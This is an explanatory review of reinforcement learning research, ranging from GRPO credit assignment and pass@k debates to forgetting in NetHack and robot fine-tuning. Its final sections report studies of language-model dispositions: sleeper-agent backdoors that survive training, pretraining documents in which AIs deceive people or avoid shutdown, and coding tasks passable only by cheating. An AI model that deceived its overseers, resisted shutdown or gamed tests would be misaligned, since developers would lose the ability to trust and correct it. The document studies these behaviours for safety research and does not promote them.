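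In practice, the program keeps the total credit that GRPO would give to the correct rollouts but moves some of it to the less likely ones. In the earlier group, GRPO gives 75% of the credit to the equation method and 25% to trial and error. With $\tau = 0.5$, the split would be about 60% to 40%. A method that doesn't appear in the group still gets nothing. When every rollout is correct, there is no credit to move, so UCPO can slow the growth of one method's lead but may not reverse it.

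The researchers trained three models on about 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

| Model | GRPO, one attempt | UCPO, one attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
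| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO improved success within 64 attempts for all three models, but lowered the smallest model's success on a single attempt by two points. The middle model's largest gain was 10 points on a 2024 competition, or three problems out of 30. UCPO also increased the variety of equations in correct solutions, from 0.182 to 0.215 on a measure of how many expressions appear in only one solution. An ordinary entropy bonus reduced this measure to 0.154, perhaps because it also rewards variety in wording and among wrong answers.

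### When the model's own votes are the reward

In the methods described so far, the reward for a correct answer does not depend on how often the model gives it. Some methods remove the checker and reward the model for agreeing with itself. In the simplest version, the model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1. The model therefore samples the leading answer most often and also gets a higher reward each time it does.

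Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and various other answers the rest of the time. In a vote among 64 rollouts, the wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one about two times in three, and training then makes it more common. Adding rollouts makes the problem worse, and with 1,000 the wrong answer wins about 97% of the time. If the two percentages were reversed, the same procedure would reliably make the correct answer more common.

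In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed both voting and methods that reward confidence, for example by using the probability the model gives its own text. They conclude that all these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences. In their experiments, performance consistently rose and then fell. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on the details of the training.

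Training on small, specialised sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when every initial majority answer was wrong. He and colleagues also found early signs of steady improvement when the reward came from outside the model's preferences, in tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

### Does RLVR only narrow what a model can do?

The 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* set off a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. According to the summary by Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, trained models did better than their base models when each had one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when each had many. Other researchers have reported that longer training produces correct solutions that the base model could not produce.

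Losing a solution method doesn't by itself explain such a reversal. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and $p$ counts all the correct methods together. The model in the first example lost most of its variety while $p$ rose from 40% to 95%, so its pass@k rose for every $k$. The average over many problems can fall only if some problems become harder for the model.

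*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses how this can happen when different problems depend on the same methods. Suppose method A always solves the same 80% of problems, and method B solves only the other 20%. The base model uses A 60% of the time, and training raises this to 99%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 79% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
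| 8 | 99.6% | 82% |
| 64 | 100% | 89% |

Training helps on a single attempt because most problems need A, but problems that need B now require many more attempts.

Liu proves that if each method has some problems on which no other method works, or on which the others rarely work, any change in the mixture that raises average success on one attempt must make some problem harder. With four methods, for example, it is enough for each to succeed at least 60% of the time on its own problems while each of the others succeeds there less than 10% of the time. Being slightly better than the others isn't enough, because a good all-round method could then replace the specialized ones without making any problem harder.

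A second assumption is that only methods with below-average overall success can solve the hardest problems. If so, the base model must overtake the trained one at some number of attempts. The base model may never overtake it if a generally successful method also solves those problems.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't expand what a model can solve. This follows from Liu's assumption that each method has a fixed success rate on each problem, so training can change only how often the model uses each method. Real models can also get better at carrying out a method. The model that Zhao and colleagues pretrained only on TinyGSM solutions improved with reinforcement learning, although it had no other set of solutions to switch from. After training on GSM8K, their larger models hardly improved on single attempts at recent competition problems, but their pass@64 improved, the opposite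 of the disputed pattern. Liu checked the theorems on artificial examples and didn't train a language model.

#### Can a neglected answer recover?

Yao and colleagues argue that both sides are right about different stages of training. At first, the language model mostly samples familiar answers, so the successful ones become more likely while the probability of a rare but better answer hardly changes. Once a familiar answer dominates, the better one can begin to take over if the language model happens to sample it, as cheating did in the honest-or-cheating model.

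The second stage occurs only if the neglected answer earns more on average. If both answers always succeed, neither has an advantage once failures have disappeared, so training does not raise the neglected answer's probability. Even a better answer may take a long time to recover because it is rarely sampled. With groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in about one group in 125. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of such answers irreversible, but a softmax policy can still sample them, so recovery is usually very slow rather than impossible.

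To keep training useful for longer, Yao and colleagues tried learning only from rollouts with negative advantages. This gave competitive accuracy and preserved much of the base model's variety. In a simple softmax model, lowering the probability of a wrong answer still raises the logits of common correct answers more than those of rare ones. But the update no longer depends on which correct answers happened to appear in the group, which removes one way for some correct answers to get ahead of others by chance.

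### Starting before pretraining is finished

Most evidence for narrowing comes from models that have already gone through several stages of training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) separated these stages in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They then trained each checkpoint in three ways: GRPO alone; supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate worked solutions; and the usual sequence of SFT followed by GRPO.

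Direct GRPO worked surprisingly early. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and from 10 billion tokens on, it matched the usual sequence. On harder competition problems, it improved on the checkpoint but fell short of SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap. A model four times as large benefited no more from GRPO than the original did.

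GRPO's effect on variety depended on whether SFT came first. GRPO raised pass@1 in both cases, but it lowered pass@32 after SFT and raised it when applied directly to a checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute the narrowing to SFT, which in this comparison used one worked solution per problem. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct GRPO.

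This doesn't settle the dispute about pass@k, because the base model's advantage may appear only with more than 32 attempts. Zhao and colleagues also found a decline in pass@64 without a separate SFT stage. But their pretraining data already contained millions of worked solutions to problems based on GSM8K, which may have had a similar effect to SFT.

Chance had a large effect at the earliest checkpoints. According to a companion post, also titled *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran GRPO four times from these checkpoints with different random seeds and reported the best run, so not every run matched the gain from 2% to 18%. At 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad one had almost identical rewards during training. On new problems, the good run improved both pass@1 and pass@32, while the bad one barely changed pass@1 and lowered pass@32. The differences between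 runs largely disappeared for checkpoints after about 10 billion tokens.

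## Fine-tuning game-playing and robot policies

Before fine-tuning a game-playing program or robot with rewards, developers often pretrain it on recorded data, for example by training it to imitate a person or another program. The policy, the critic's estimates of future reward, and the recorded data can all carry over into fine-tuning. Developers can keep or discard each of them separately, so experiments can show which ones still make a difference later.

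### Losing a skill before the agent can use it

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied agents that can't practise all their old skills at the start of fine-tuning. They divided situations into close ones, which the agent meets near the start of every attempt, and far ones, which it can reach only through the close ones. In a video game, the first level is close and the later levels are far. Early in fine-tuning, almost all new experience comes from close situations. Training on this experience changes weights that the network also uses in far situations, where the agent collects no data that could correct the damage.

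One of their examples is a game on a line, where the agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. Its only input is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and the log-odds of stepping right are $w$ times the input, plus $b$. Pretraining covers only the walk home. If an update on the way out raises $b$ by $\delta$, it also changes $w$ by $-c\delta$. The log-odds of stepping right then rise by $(1+c^2)\delta$ on the way out and by $(1-c^2)\delta$ on the way home, where stepping right is a mistake. When $c = 0.1$, 98% of the change carries over to the walk home, and when $c = 1$, none of it does. In the experiments, the agent forgot more when $c$ was small and when the apple was farther away, because a longer walk out meant it took longer to reach the part covered in pretraining.

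Forgetting can also leave the agent with a permanently worse policy. In another example, the agent starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 with probability $\theta$, for a reward of 1. Otherwise it stays and gets nothing. In state 1 it stays with probability $f$, again for a reward of 1, and otherwise it returns to state 0 and loses 1. A single number controls both choices, because

$$f = 2\left|\theta - \tfrac12\right|.$$

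Pretraining in state 1 alone leaves the agent at $\theta = 0$ and $f = 1$, so it behaves perfectly in state 1 but never reaches it. Fine-tuning from state 0 raises $\theta$, which lowers $f$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's expected total reward rises to 2.22 at $\theta = 0.11$, falls to 0.34 at $\theta = 0.5$ and rises to 10 at $\theta = 1$, so gradient training stops at 2.22. If $f$ had stayed at 1, the total would have kept rising to 10.

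### From toy examples to NetHack

These agents have so few parameters that old and new skills almost inevitably interfere with each other. Wołczyk and colleagues found the same problem in much larger networks. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple room by room, they pretrained an agent from Room 7 onwards and then fine-tuned it on the whole game. The agent needed about 20 million steps to reach Room 7 again. By then its success rate in that room had dropped considerably, and further practice there did not fully restore it.

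They also gave a simulated robot arm four sub-tasks in a row: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a bolt out of a wall and pushing an object around a wall. The pretrained agent had already mastered the last two, and whether it kept those skills depended on how soon it got to use them. In the original order, plain fine-tuning worked no better than training a new network from scratch. When the two familiar sub-tasks came first, the agent forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning did about as well as any other method.

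NetHack is a dungeon game whose levels are different every time. The pretrained policy was a neural network trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written bot. It scored about 5,200 points, but unlike the bot, it rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning therefore took place almost entirely on that level, so small errors in the imitation had the same effect as missing skills.

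The researchers tried several ways of retaining the old policy while training on the game's score. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old behaviour. If $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$ and $F_i$ measures its importance, using Fisher information, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i^* - \theta_i)^2.$$

The other two methods in the table penalise differences between the old and new policies' action probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

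| Training | What the penalty protects | NetHack score |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, no fine-tuning | – | 5,218 |
| From scratch | – | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 647 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | Important weights | 3,976 |
| With behavioural cloning | Behaviour in recorded situations | 7,610 |
| With kickstarting | Behaviour in situations the agent now visits | 10,588 |

After plain fine-tuning, the agent scored lower than one that had never seen the bot's games. Kickstarting reached twice the old policy's score, the best result for a neural network at the time. The penalties may not account for all of the improvement, because the runs with a penalty also left out the entropy bonus, which pushes a policy away from its old behaviour. All the scores are for one character, the Human Monk.

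The best method depends on which situations the old policy handles well. Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot tasks because it also made the agent copy the old policy in the early rooms and sub-tasks, which that policy had never learned to handle. Behavioural cloning avoided this by having the agent rehearse only situations the old policy had learned, and the robot completed all four sub-tasks in 80% of attempts. Even in NetHack, kickstarting had trouble preserving one skill, solving the Sokoban puzzle levels. The agent doesn't reach these levels early in fine-tuning, so kickstarting couldn't rehearse the skill then, while behavioural cloning could use the bot's recordings.

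Here, the early part of fine-tuning determines which skills survive from pretraining, whereas in an urn learner early rewards keep their weight too long. The effects of pretraining don't all fade at the same rate. A skill that the agent practises from the start can last indefinitely, while one that it can't practise may disappear before it becomes useful. The loss also grows with the delay before the agent can practise the skill. Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much pretraining helped on the last robot sub-task, on a scale where 0 means no better than training from scratch and 1 means perfect throughout. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 with one new sub-task at the start of the sequence and about 0 with four, although the estimates are imprecise. Behavioural cloning scored at least 0.93 in every case.

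### Whether old value estimates help

The retention methods in these experiments protected only the policy. Many robot-learning methods also pretrain a critic, or Q-function, because its estimates guide which actions the policy learns to favour. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining the critic is worthwhile. The researchers used six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a block, fitting a tool onto a peg and solving a puzzle with lights. In each task they fine-tuned the same pretrained policy twice, once with a pretrained critic and once with one that had random weights. Both versions kept the old data in the replay buffer.

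The pretrained critic gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped early on, the advantage disappeared with further training. The results were similar with 20 updates per step instead of one, and with a second learning method. Each result comes from only three runs, so a small lasting benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Dong and colleagues attribute this to what a critic learns. The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a critic pretrained on the old policy's data learns the value of each action when the old policy takes over from there. Suppose a robot can hold a tool by the handle or by the end, and the old policy then fits it onto a peg 80% of the time from the handle and 60% from the end. The pretrained critic ranks the handle higher. If fine-tuning could raise these rates to 90% and 100%, that ranking would steer the policy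 toward the worse grip.

To check the explanation, they trained a policy that succeeded almost every time and compared its critic with critics from fully trained reinforcement learning agents. The two kinds of critic ranked actions similarly, but still not identically. Three methods of improving the critic on the old data alone didn't eliminate the differences.

They also found that a single policy tends to choose nearly the same action each time it is in the same situation, so its critic learns little about the alternatives. Their remedy, Initialization via Policy Ensemble, trains several policies on the same demonstrations and fills the replay buffer with attempts by all of them. This improved fine-tuning performance by 26% on average compared with using an ordinary pretrained critic. Using more policies generally helped even when the total number of attempts stayed the same.

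The old data may also explain part of the main result, because a new critic could learn from the same recordings that had trained the old one and quickly catch up. The experiment shows that old value estimates add little when the data used to train them are still available, but it doesn't show what happens when those data are gone.

### Fine-tuning without the old data

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep the pretrained policy and critic but discard the recordings. With three standard methods, performance fell as soon as fine-tuning began. On one simulated kitchen task, performance with two of the methods dropped almost to zero and never recovered. With the third, it recovered but hardly improved on the pretrained level. Zhou and colleagues call an early drop "unlearning" if the agent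 can still recover and "forgetting" if recovery becomes nearly impossible.

Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the critic. Pretraining methods often make the critic assign low values to actions that are missing from the data, because the data doesn't show that these actions are safe. When the agent starts acting, it soon meets unfamiliar situations. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a situation that is really worth 10, but the critic values that situation at only 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, training then moves the action's value towards about 4 instead of 9.9, and the error spreads to earlier actions through their own targets. If the training method also keeps penalising unfamiliar actions, their values fall further. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. The critic eventually recovers, but by then the policy has followed the bad estimates and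 lost its old behaviour.

In Warm-Start RL, the agent first acts for 5,000 steps without changing its policy or critic, and stores the resulting data. It then begins ordinary reinforcement learning with these data and no pessimism. Without the warm-up, performance was worse or varied much more between runs. The warm-up also worked better than keeping the same number of transitions from the old dataset, so data that match the agent's current behaviour seem to help the critic more than old data do. Warm-Start RL learned at least as fast as methods that kept the whole old dataset, and usually reached a higher final performance.

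Zhou and colleagues also tested which pretrained part mattered. Starting with the old policy was crucial for fast learning in the kitchen tasks. Starting with the old critic brought no extra benefit in some groups of tasks but clearly sped up learning in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. They suggest that the AntMaze recordings cover a wider range of situations and so produce a better critic.

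This qualifies the result from the six robot-arm tasks. Pretrained value estimates can help if they contain information that the agent would have to collect again to train a new critic. The two experiments differ both in how much the recordings cover and in whether the agent keeps them, so they don't show which difference matters more.

### When to rely on the old policy or the old data

Developers still have to decide which part of an agent's history to preserve. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding by comparing the pretrained policy's average reward with the average reward in the recordings. If the policy's average is clearly higher (the superior regime), fine-tuning should stay close to the policy. If it is clearly lower (the inferior regime), the agent should keep training on the recordings, because they contain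 better behaviour than the policy has learned. If the two averages are similar (the comparable regime), either approach should work about equally well.

The regime depends on the pretraining method as well as the data. In one kitchen dataset, the recorded attempts have an average score of 0.59. From these recordings, one pretraining method produced a policy that scored 0.76, which is in the superior regime, and another produced a policy that scored 0.13, which is in the inferior regime.

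Li and colleagues tested the rule on 21 datasets with three pretraining methods, giving 63 settings. To stay close to the pretrained policy, they used either a warm-up like Zhou and colleagues' or the original pretraining method's pessimism, which discourages actions unlike those the agent has recently taken. To rely on the data, they took half of every training batch from the recordings, with or without resetting the network first. They then compared the better of the two policy-based methods with the better of the two data-based methods.

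| Regime | Predicted result | Correct predictions | Opposite results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Staying close to the policy works better | 24 of 32 | 2 |
| Comparable | No clear difference | 2 of 8 | – |
| Inferior | Relying on the data works better | 19 of 23 | 1 |

The rule was right in 45 settings, or 71%. Always favoring the old policy would have been right in 27. The rule did poorly in the comparable regime, although the average difference between the two approaches was less than 0.1 in six of that regime's eight settings. The overall figure depends on how large a difference counts as clear, which Li and colleagues set at 0.05. With no margin, the rule would have been right in 46 settings, and with a margin of 0.1, in 37.

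*RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*, Li, Ni and colleagues' summary of the same 3,780 training runs, stresses that even when the rule predicts correctly, it picks a class of methods and not a particular one. To compare methods, the paper splits an agent's net improvement into how far its performance falls below the better of the old policy and the old data, and how much it then gains from that low point. This split is true by definition, but it shows why preserving as much as possible isn't always best, since a larger gain can outweigh a larger drop.

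| Regime and method | Largest drop | Gain from lowest point | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, warm-up | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Superior, pessimism and old data | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Inferior, warm-up | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Inferior, old data and reset | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

In the superior regime, combining pessimism with the old data prevented most of the early drop but also limited later learning. In the inferior regime, resetting the network and keeping the data, as Nikishin and colleagues did to counter the primacy bias, gave the best average result after 500,000 steps. But the more cautious combination of pessimism and old data was slightly ahead after 50,000 steps, because a reset lowers performance so much at first that it helps only in a long run.

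The rule applies to agents pretrained and fine-tuned on the same task. It doesn't cover cases like Montezuma's Revenge, where Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained the agent on only part of the game. Such an agent would score badly if it started in the first room, even though it had learned useful skills for later rooms.

### Which part of the history lasted

The old policy gave the most lasting benefit when it was already good, but it was easy to damage. In NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and the robot sequence, it needed protection until the agent could practise its old skills again. In the kitchen tasks, a short warm-up was enough. Old value estimates helped in AntMaze but gave no lasting advantage in the six robot-arm tasks. The recordings mattered most when they contained better behaviour than the policy had learned from them. In those cases, an agent could benefit from the recordings even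 after losing everything in its network.

None of these experiments varied only the order of early rewards. Rearranging the robot's sub-tasks came closest, but it also changed which situations the agent had to get through before it could use its old skills. A direct test would give copies of one pretrained agent the same first batch of experience in different orders, then continue training them all identically.

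## Whether a language model's early dispositions survive later training

In the game and robot experiments, the skills that survived fine-tuning were mostly those the agent could soon practise. Developers of language models also care about dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways across many situations, such as refusing requests, deceiving users or admitting mistakes. A model may pick up dispositions during pretraining, before it goes through post-training, the several later stages that turn it into an assistant and improve its reasoning. Early work to shape and test these dispositions is largely wasted unless they survive post-training.

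### Two expectations

AI safety researchers distinguish between high and low path dependence in training. If path dependence is high, a network keeps using the mechanisms it forms early. A developer could examine a half-trained model, while it is still fairly simple, and expect the findings to hold for the finished one. But two companies with slightly different training recipes might get very different models. If path dependence is low, late training replaces early mechanisms with better ones, and different runs produce similar models. A developer would then learn little about the finished model by examining it early, but a recipe that worked once should work again.

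Evidence of path dependence has to come from models that start differently, go through the same later training and still behave differently afterwards. Persistence alone isn't enough, because every run might produce the same disposition.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory is a version of the first view. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, which creates an influence on later decisions in similar situations. Pope and Turner call these influences shards and think human values consist of them. Supporters expect the values of artificial learners to depend heavily on what earned reward first, partly because an early shard can keep later ones from forming. For example,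 someone who already cares about health may avoid sweet shops and so never develop much of a taste for sweets.

The opposing view is that enough training makes models with different early dispositions converge. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward. A disposition that happened to accompany reward on the first tasks will reduce reward on some later ones, so fewer such dispositions should survive as the training tasks become more varied. The proof that the exact policy gradient always converges to the best action is an idealised form of this argument.

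Whether early dispositions survive may also depend on how long pretraining lasted. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* compares two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which differ mainly in that RoBERTa was pretrained for much longer and on more data. If two fine-tuned copies of a model work in similar ways, their weights can usually be blended without making the result worse. Blending works for copies of RoBERTa but often fails for copies of BERT. The post infers that fine-tuning depends less on chance when pretraining has come closer to its limit, and that the largest models of the time were still far from that point. This evidence is indirect, comes from a few small models, and covers only supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs fit the general idea, since differences between random seeds largely disappeared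 at later pretraining checkpoints.

### How reward acts on a disposition

Both views leave out how a disposition affects reward during the later training. Suppose a model follows one of two fixed policies, and only the first has a certain disposition. The model follows that policy with probability $p$. The policies earn average rewards of $r_1$ and $r_0$ on the training tasks. Under the exact policy gradient with softmax, the log-odds of the first policy change with each update by

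$$2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only rewards on the training tasks enter this formula. How much good or harm the disposition does elsewhere has no effect.

| The disposition on the later training tasks | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| Lowers reward | It erodes |
| Makes no difference to reward | It persists, apart from random drift |
| Comes with other behaviour that earns more | It grows |
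| Never shows | Nothing directly, though changes to shared weights may alter it |

Later training can be slow to remove a disposition. At a learning rate of 0.1, a disposition that lowers the average reward by 0.1 takes about 1,200 updates to fall from 50% to 5%, and another 4,200 to fall to 1%. The decline slows because the model shows the disposition less and less often. If the disposition lowers the reward by only 0.01, both times are ten times as long. If a developer stops training early, the model may therefore keep a disposition that lowers its reward.

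A disposition that doesn't affect reward can also grow if it belongs to the most common of several equally successful ways of solving a task, as one style of quotation mark did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Supervised fine-tuning works similarly, with the training text in place of the reward. It weakens dispositions that make the text less likely and has little direct effect on those unrelated to it.

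### Goals that outlast their rewards

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied small neural-network agents that steer through mazes, not language models. All of the agents' early training was reinforcement learning. In each stage of training, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents had one stage of three million steps, and others had a second stage with a different goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

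After training on a second goal, the agents still valued the colour and shape of the first, even when the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of the values it gives the object's colour and shape. All values start at zero, and training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until they total 10.

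| First goal, then second goal | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black diamond | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent starts the second stage already halfway to the required attraction, because it values red. The remaining increase is split equally between red and diamond, so diamond gets only 2.5. The value of crosses stays at 5, because the mazes in the second stage contain no crosses and the agent loses no reward by liking them. Reversing the order of the goals reverses which shape the agent prefers. Brown and Young also found strong effects of order when the goals shared a feature. Their own model works on the same principle but allows agents to learn some features more readily than others. Crosses had the strongest influence and black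 the weakest.

More training on the second goal wouldn't remove the old preference in this simple model. That preference would hurt the agent's performance if the mazes also contained crosses that led it on detours. Each of the 108 training histories in this analysis had only one agent, so the general patterns are better established than the result for any single history.

### Selecting a policy along with its refusals

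Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which a harmful disposition comes with a useful one. They started with a billion-weight version of Google's Gemma and gave it multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Every response starts with the character's name, which shows which policy the model is following. The fine-tuning data contained 375 questions, each appearing under both labels with a response from each character.

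The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labelled A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on A |
|---|---|---|
| Responses as Alice | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Accuracy on A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on B | 40% | 0% |

The model could still answer questions under label A that it refused under label B, since the two sets contain the same questions with different labels. It scored 63% on A, close to the 65% Gemma scored before any of this training. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model responded as Bob and its accuracy on A fell to zero. These results are good evidence that training selected a policy without destroying a skill, but they don't show whether the unused policy is still intact. If it is, a model trained on A should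 answer B questions correctly when made to begin its response as Bob.

Alice's share of the responses doubled, but accuracy on A did not. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to scoring only the model's single most likely response, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%.

Alice's refusals on B never earned reward, since training included no B questions. They spread because the same policy also gave correct answers on A. Barzdukas and colleagues contrast this with earlier "sleeper agent" experiments, in which supervised training taught a model a bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. That behaviour survived reinforcement learning on prompts without the phrase, whereas training made the unwanted behaviour more common in the Alice and Bob experiment.

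The effect also appeared with 20 policies. Each policy answered questions under three of six labels and refused the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the only policy that answered all three. Accuracy on those labels rose to about 60%, while accuracy on the other three fell to zero.

#### Policies that stop at a certain year

In another experiment, the labels were years. The supervised data mixed three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused anything later. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the data, respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 raised the second policy's share of responses to 81%, and further training on questions from 2026 raised the third's to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout because every policy refused them.

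The first round of reinforcement learning also tests what happens when two policies are rewarded equally. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer questions from 2025, so they earn the same reward on them. The 2025 policy led by 3:1 in the supervised data and by at least 4:1 after this round, since all other responses together made up only 19%. Its lead grew even though the reward didn't favor it. The two policies earned different rewards on questions from 2026, and the 2026 policy, which had been behind, then took over.

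Barzdukas and colleagues got similar results with other language models, including one with 27 billion weights, and with two sets of questions that differ in content rather than in an added label. The separation was less complete when the policies differed in the language of their reasoning rather than in a stated name. After training on B, the model usually refused A questions but occasionally reasoned in English and answered them correctly.

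The researchers chose which behaviours belonged together and taught them to the model as fixed packages. An ordinary language model may combine its dispositions more loosely, so rewarding one of them might have little effect on the others. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can spread a disposition it never rewards, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

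Pretraining datasets contain many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to research on how such systems might deceive people. A model that learns to predict this text might learn to expect AI assistants to behave badly, and then behave that way when told it is one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The models' early training was next-token prediction, which uses no reward.

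The researchers trained all the models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer texts. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. They added invented articles, stories and lectures to the data for two others, where these made up about 1% of the total. In one set of these documents, an AI facing a difficult choice acts as its developers intend, while in the other it deceives people, avoids being shut down or otherwise misbehaves.

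Each model chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 short scenarios. The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and podcasts. The documents didn't cover the rest, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

| Data about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
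| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, including on textbook questions, while bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to those questions. Removing AI discussion also helped, but less than adding good examples did.

#### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training. They first learned to imitate 2.15 million conversations, then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two given responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. Because the two had the same post-training, comparing them can reveal path dependence.

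After post-training, the model pretrained with examples of bad behaviour behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target that behaviour. If so, the early data had a lasting effect, but the opposite of the one we would expect if dispositions simply persisted.

The researchers also varied when they added the documents. The later additions used about a tenth as many tokens of invented text. The table again gives the share of bad choices on article questions before post-training.

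| When the documents were added | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 9.2% | 50.8% |
| During midtraining | 6.0% | 67.2% |
| In the last 1% of training | 0.9% | 73.5% |

Recent documents thus had a stronger effect than documents spread over the whole of training. But post-training largely removed this advantage for the good examples. The share of bad choices rose to 15.2% in the model trained on the good examples last, and to 13.2% in the model trained on them throughout. Including the documents early therefore seems to matter much less than including them at all. When the bad examples came late, however, some of the increase in bad choices survived post-training.

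The persistence of the good disposition is less surprising given that post-training did little to target it directly. The safety data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test covered deception and seeking power. Post-training also included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each dataset had only one pretraining run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

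### A test closer to commercial training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests a model about the size of its o4-mini, using a training process similar to the one OpenAI uses for its products. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on the same number of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any effect of the examples.

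The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On the original two-choice scenarios, the copy with good examples still did best and the copy with bad examples worst, but the gaps were smaller than before. In conversations, these two copies mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy with bad examples did better than the one with good examples. On tasks where the model acts more independently, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

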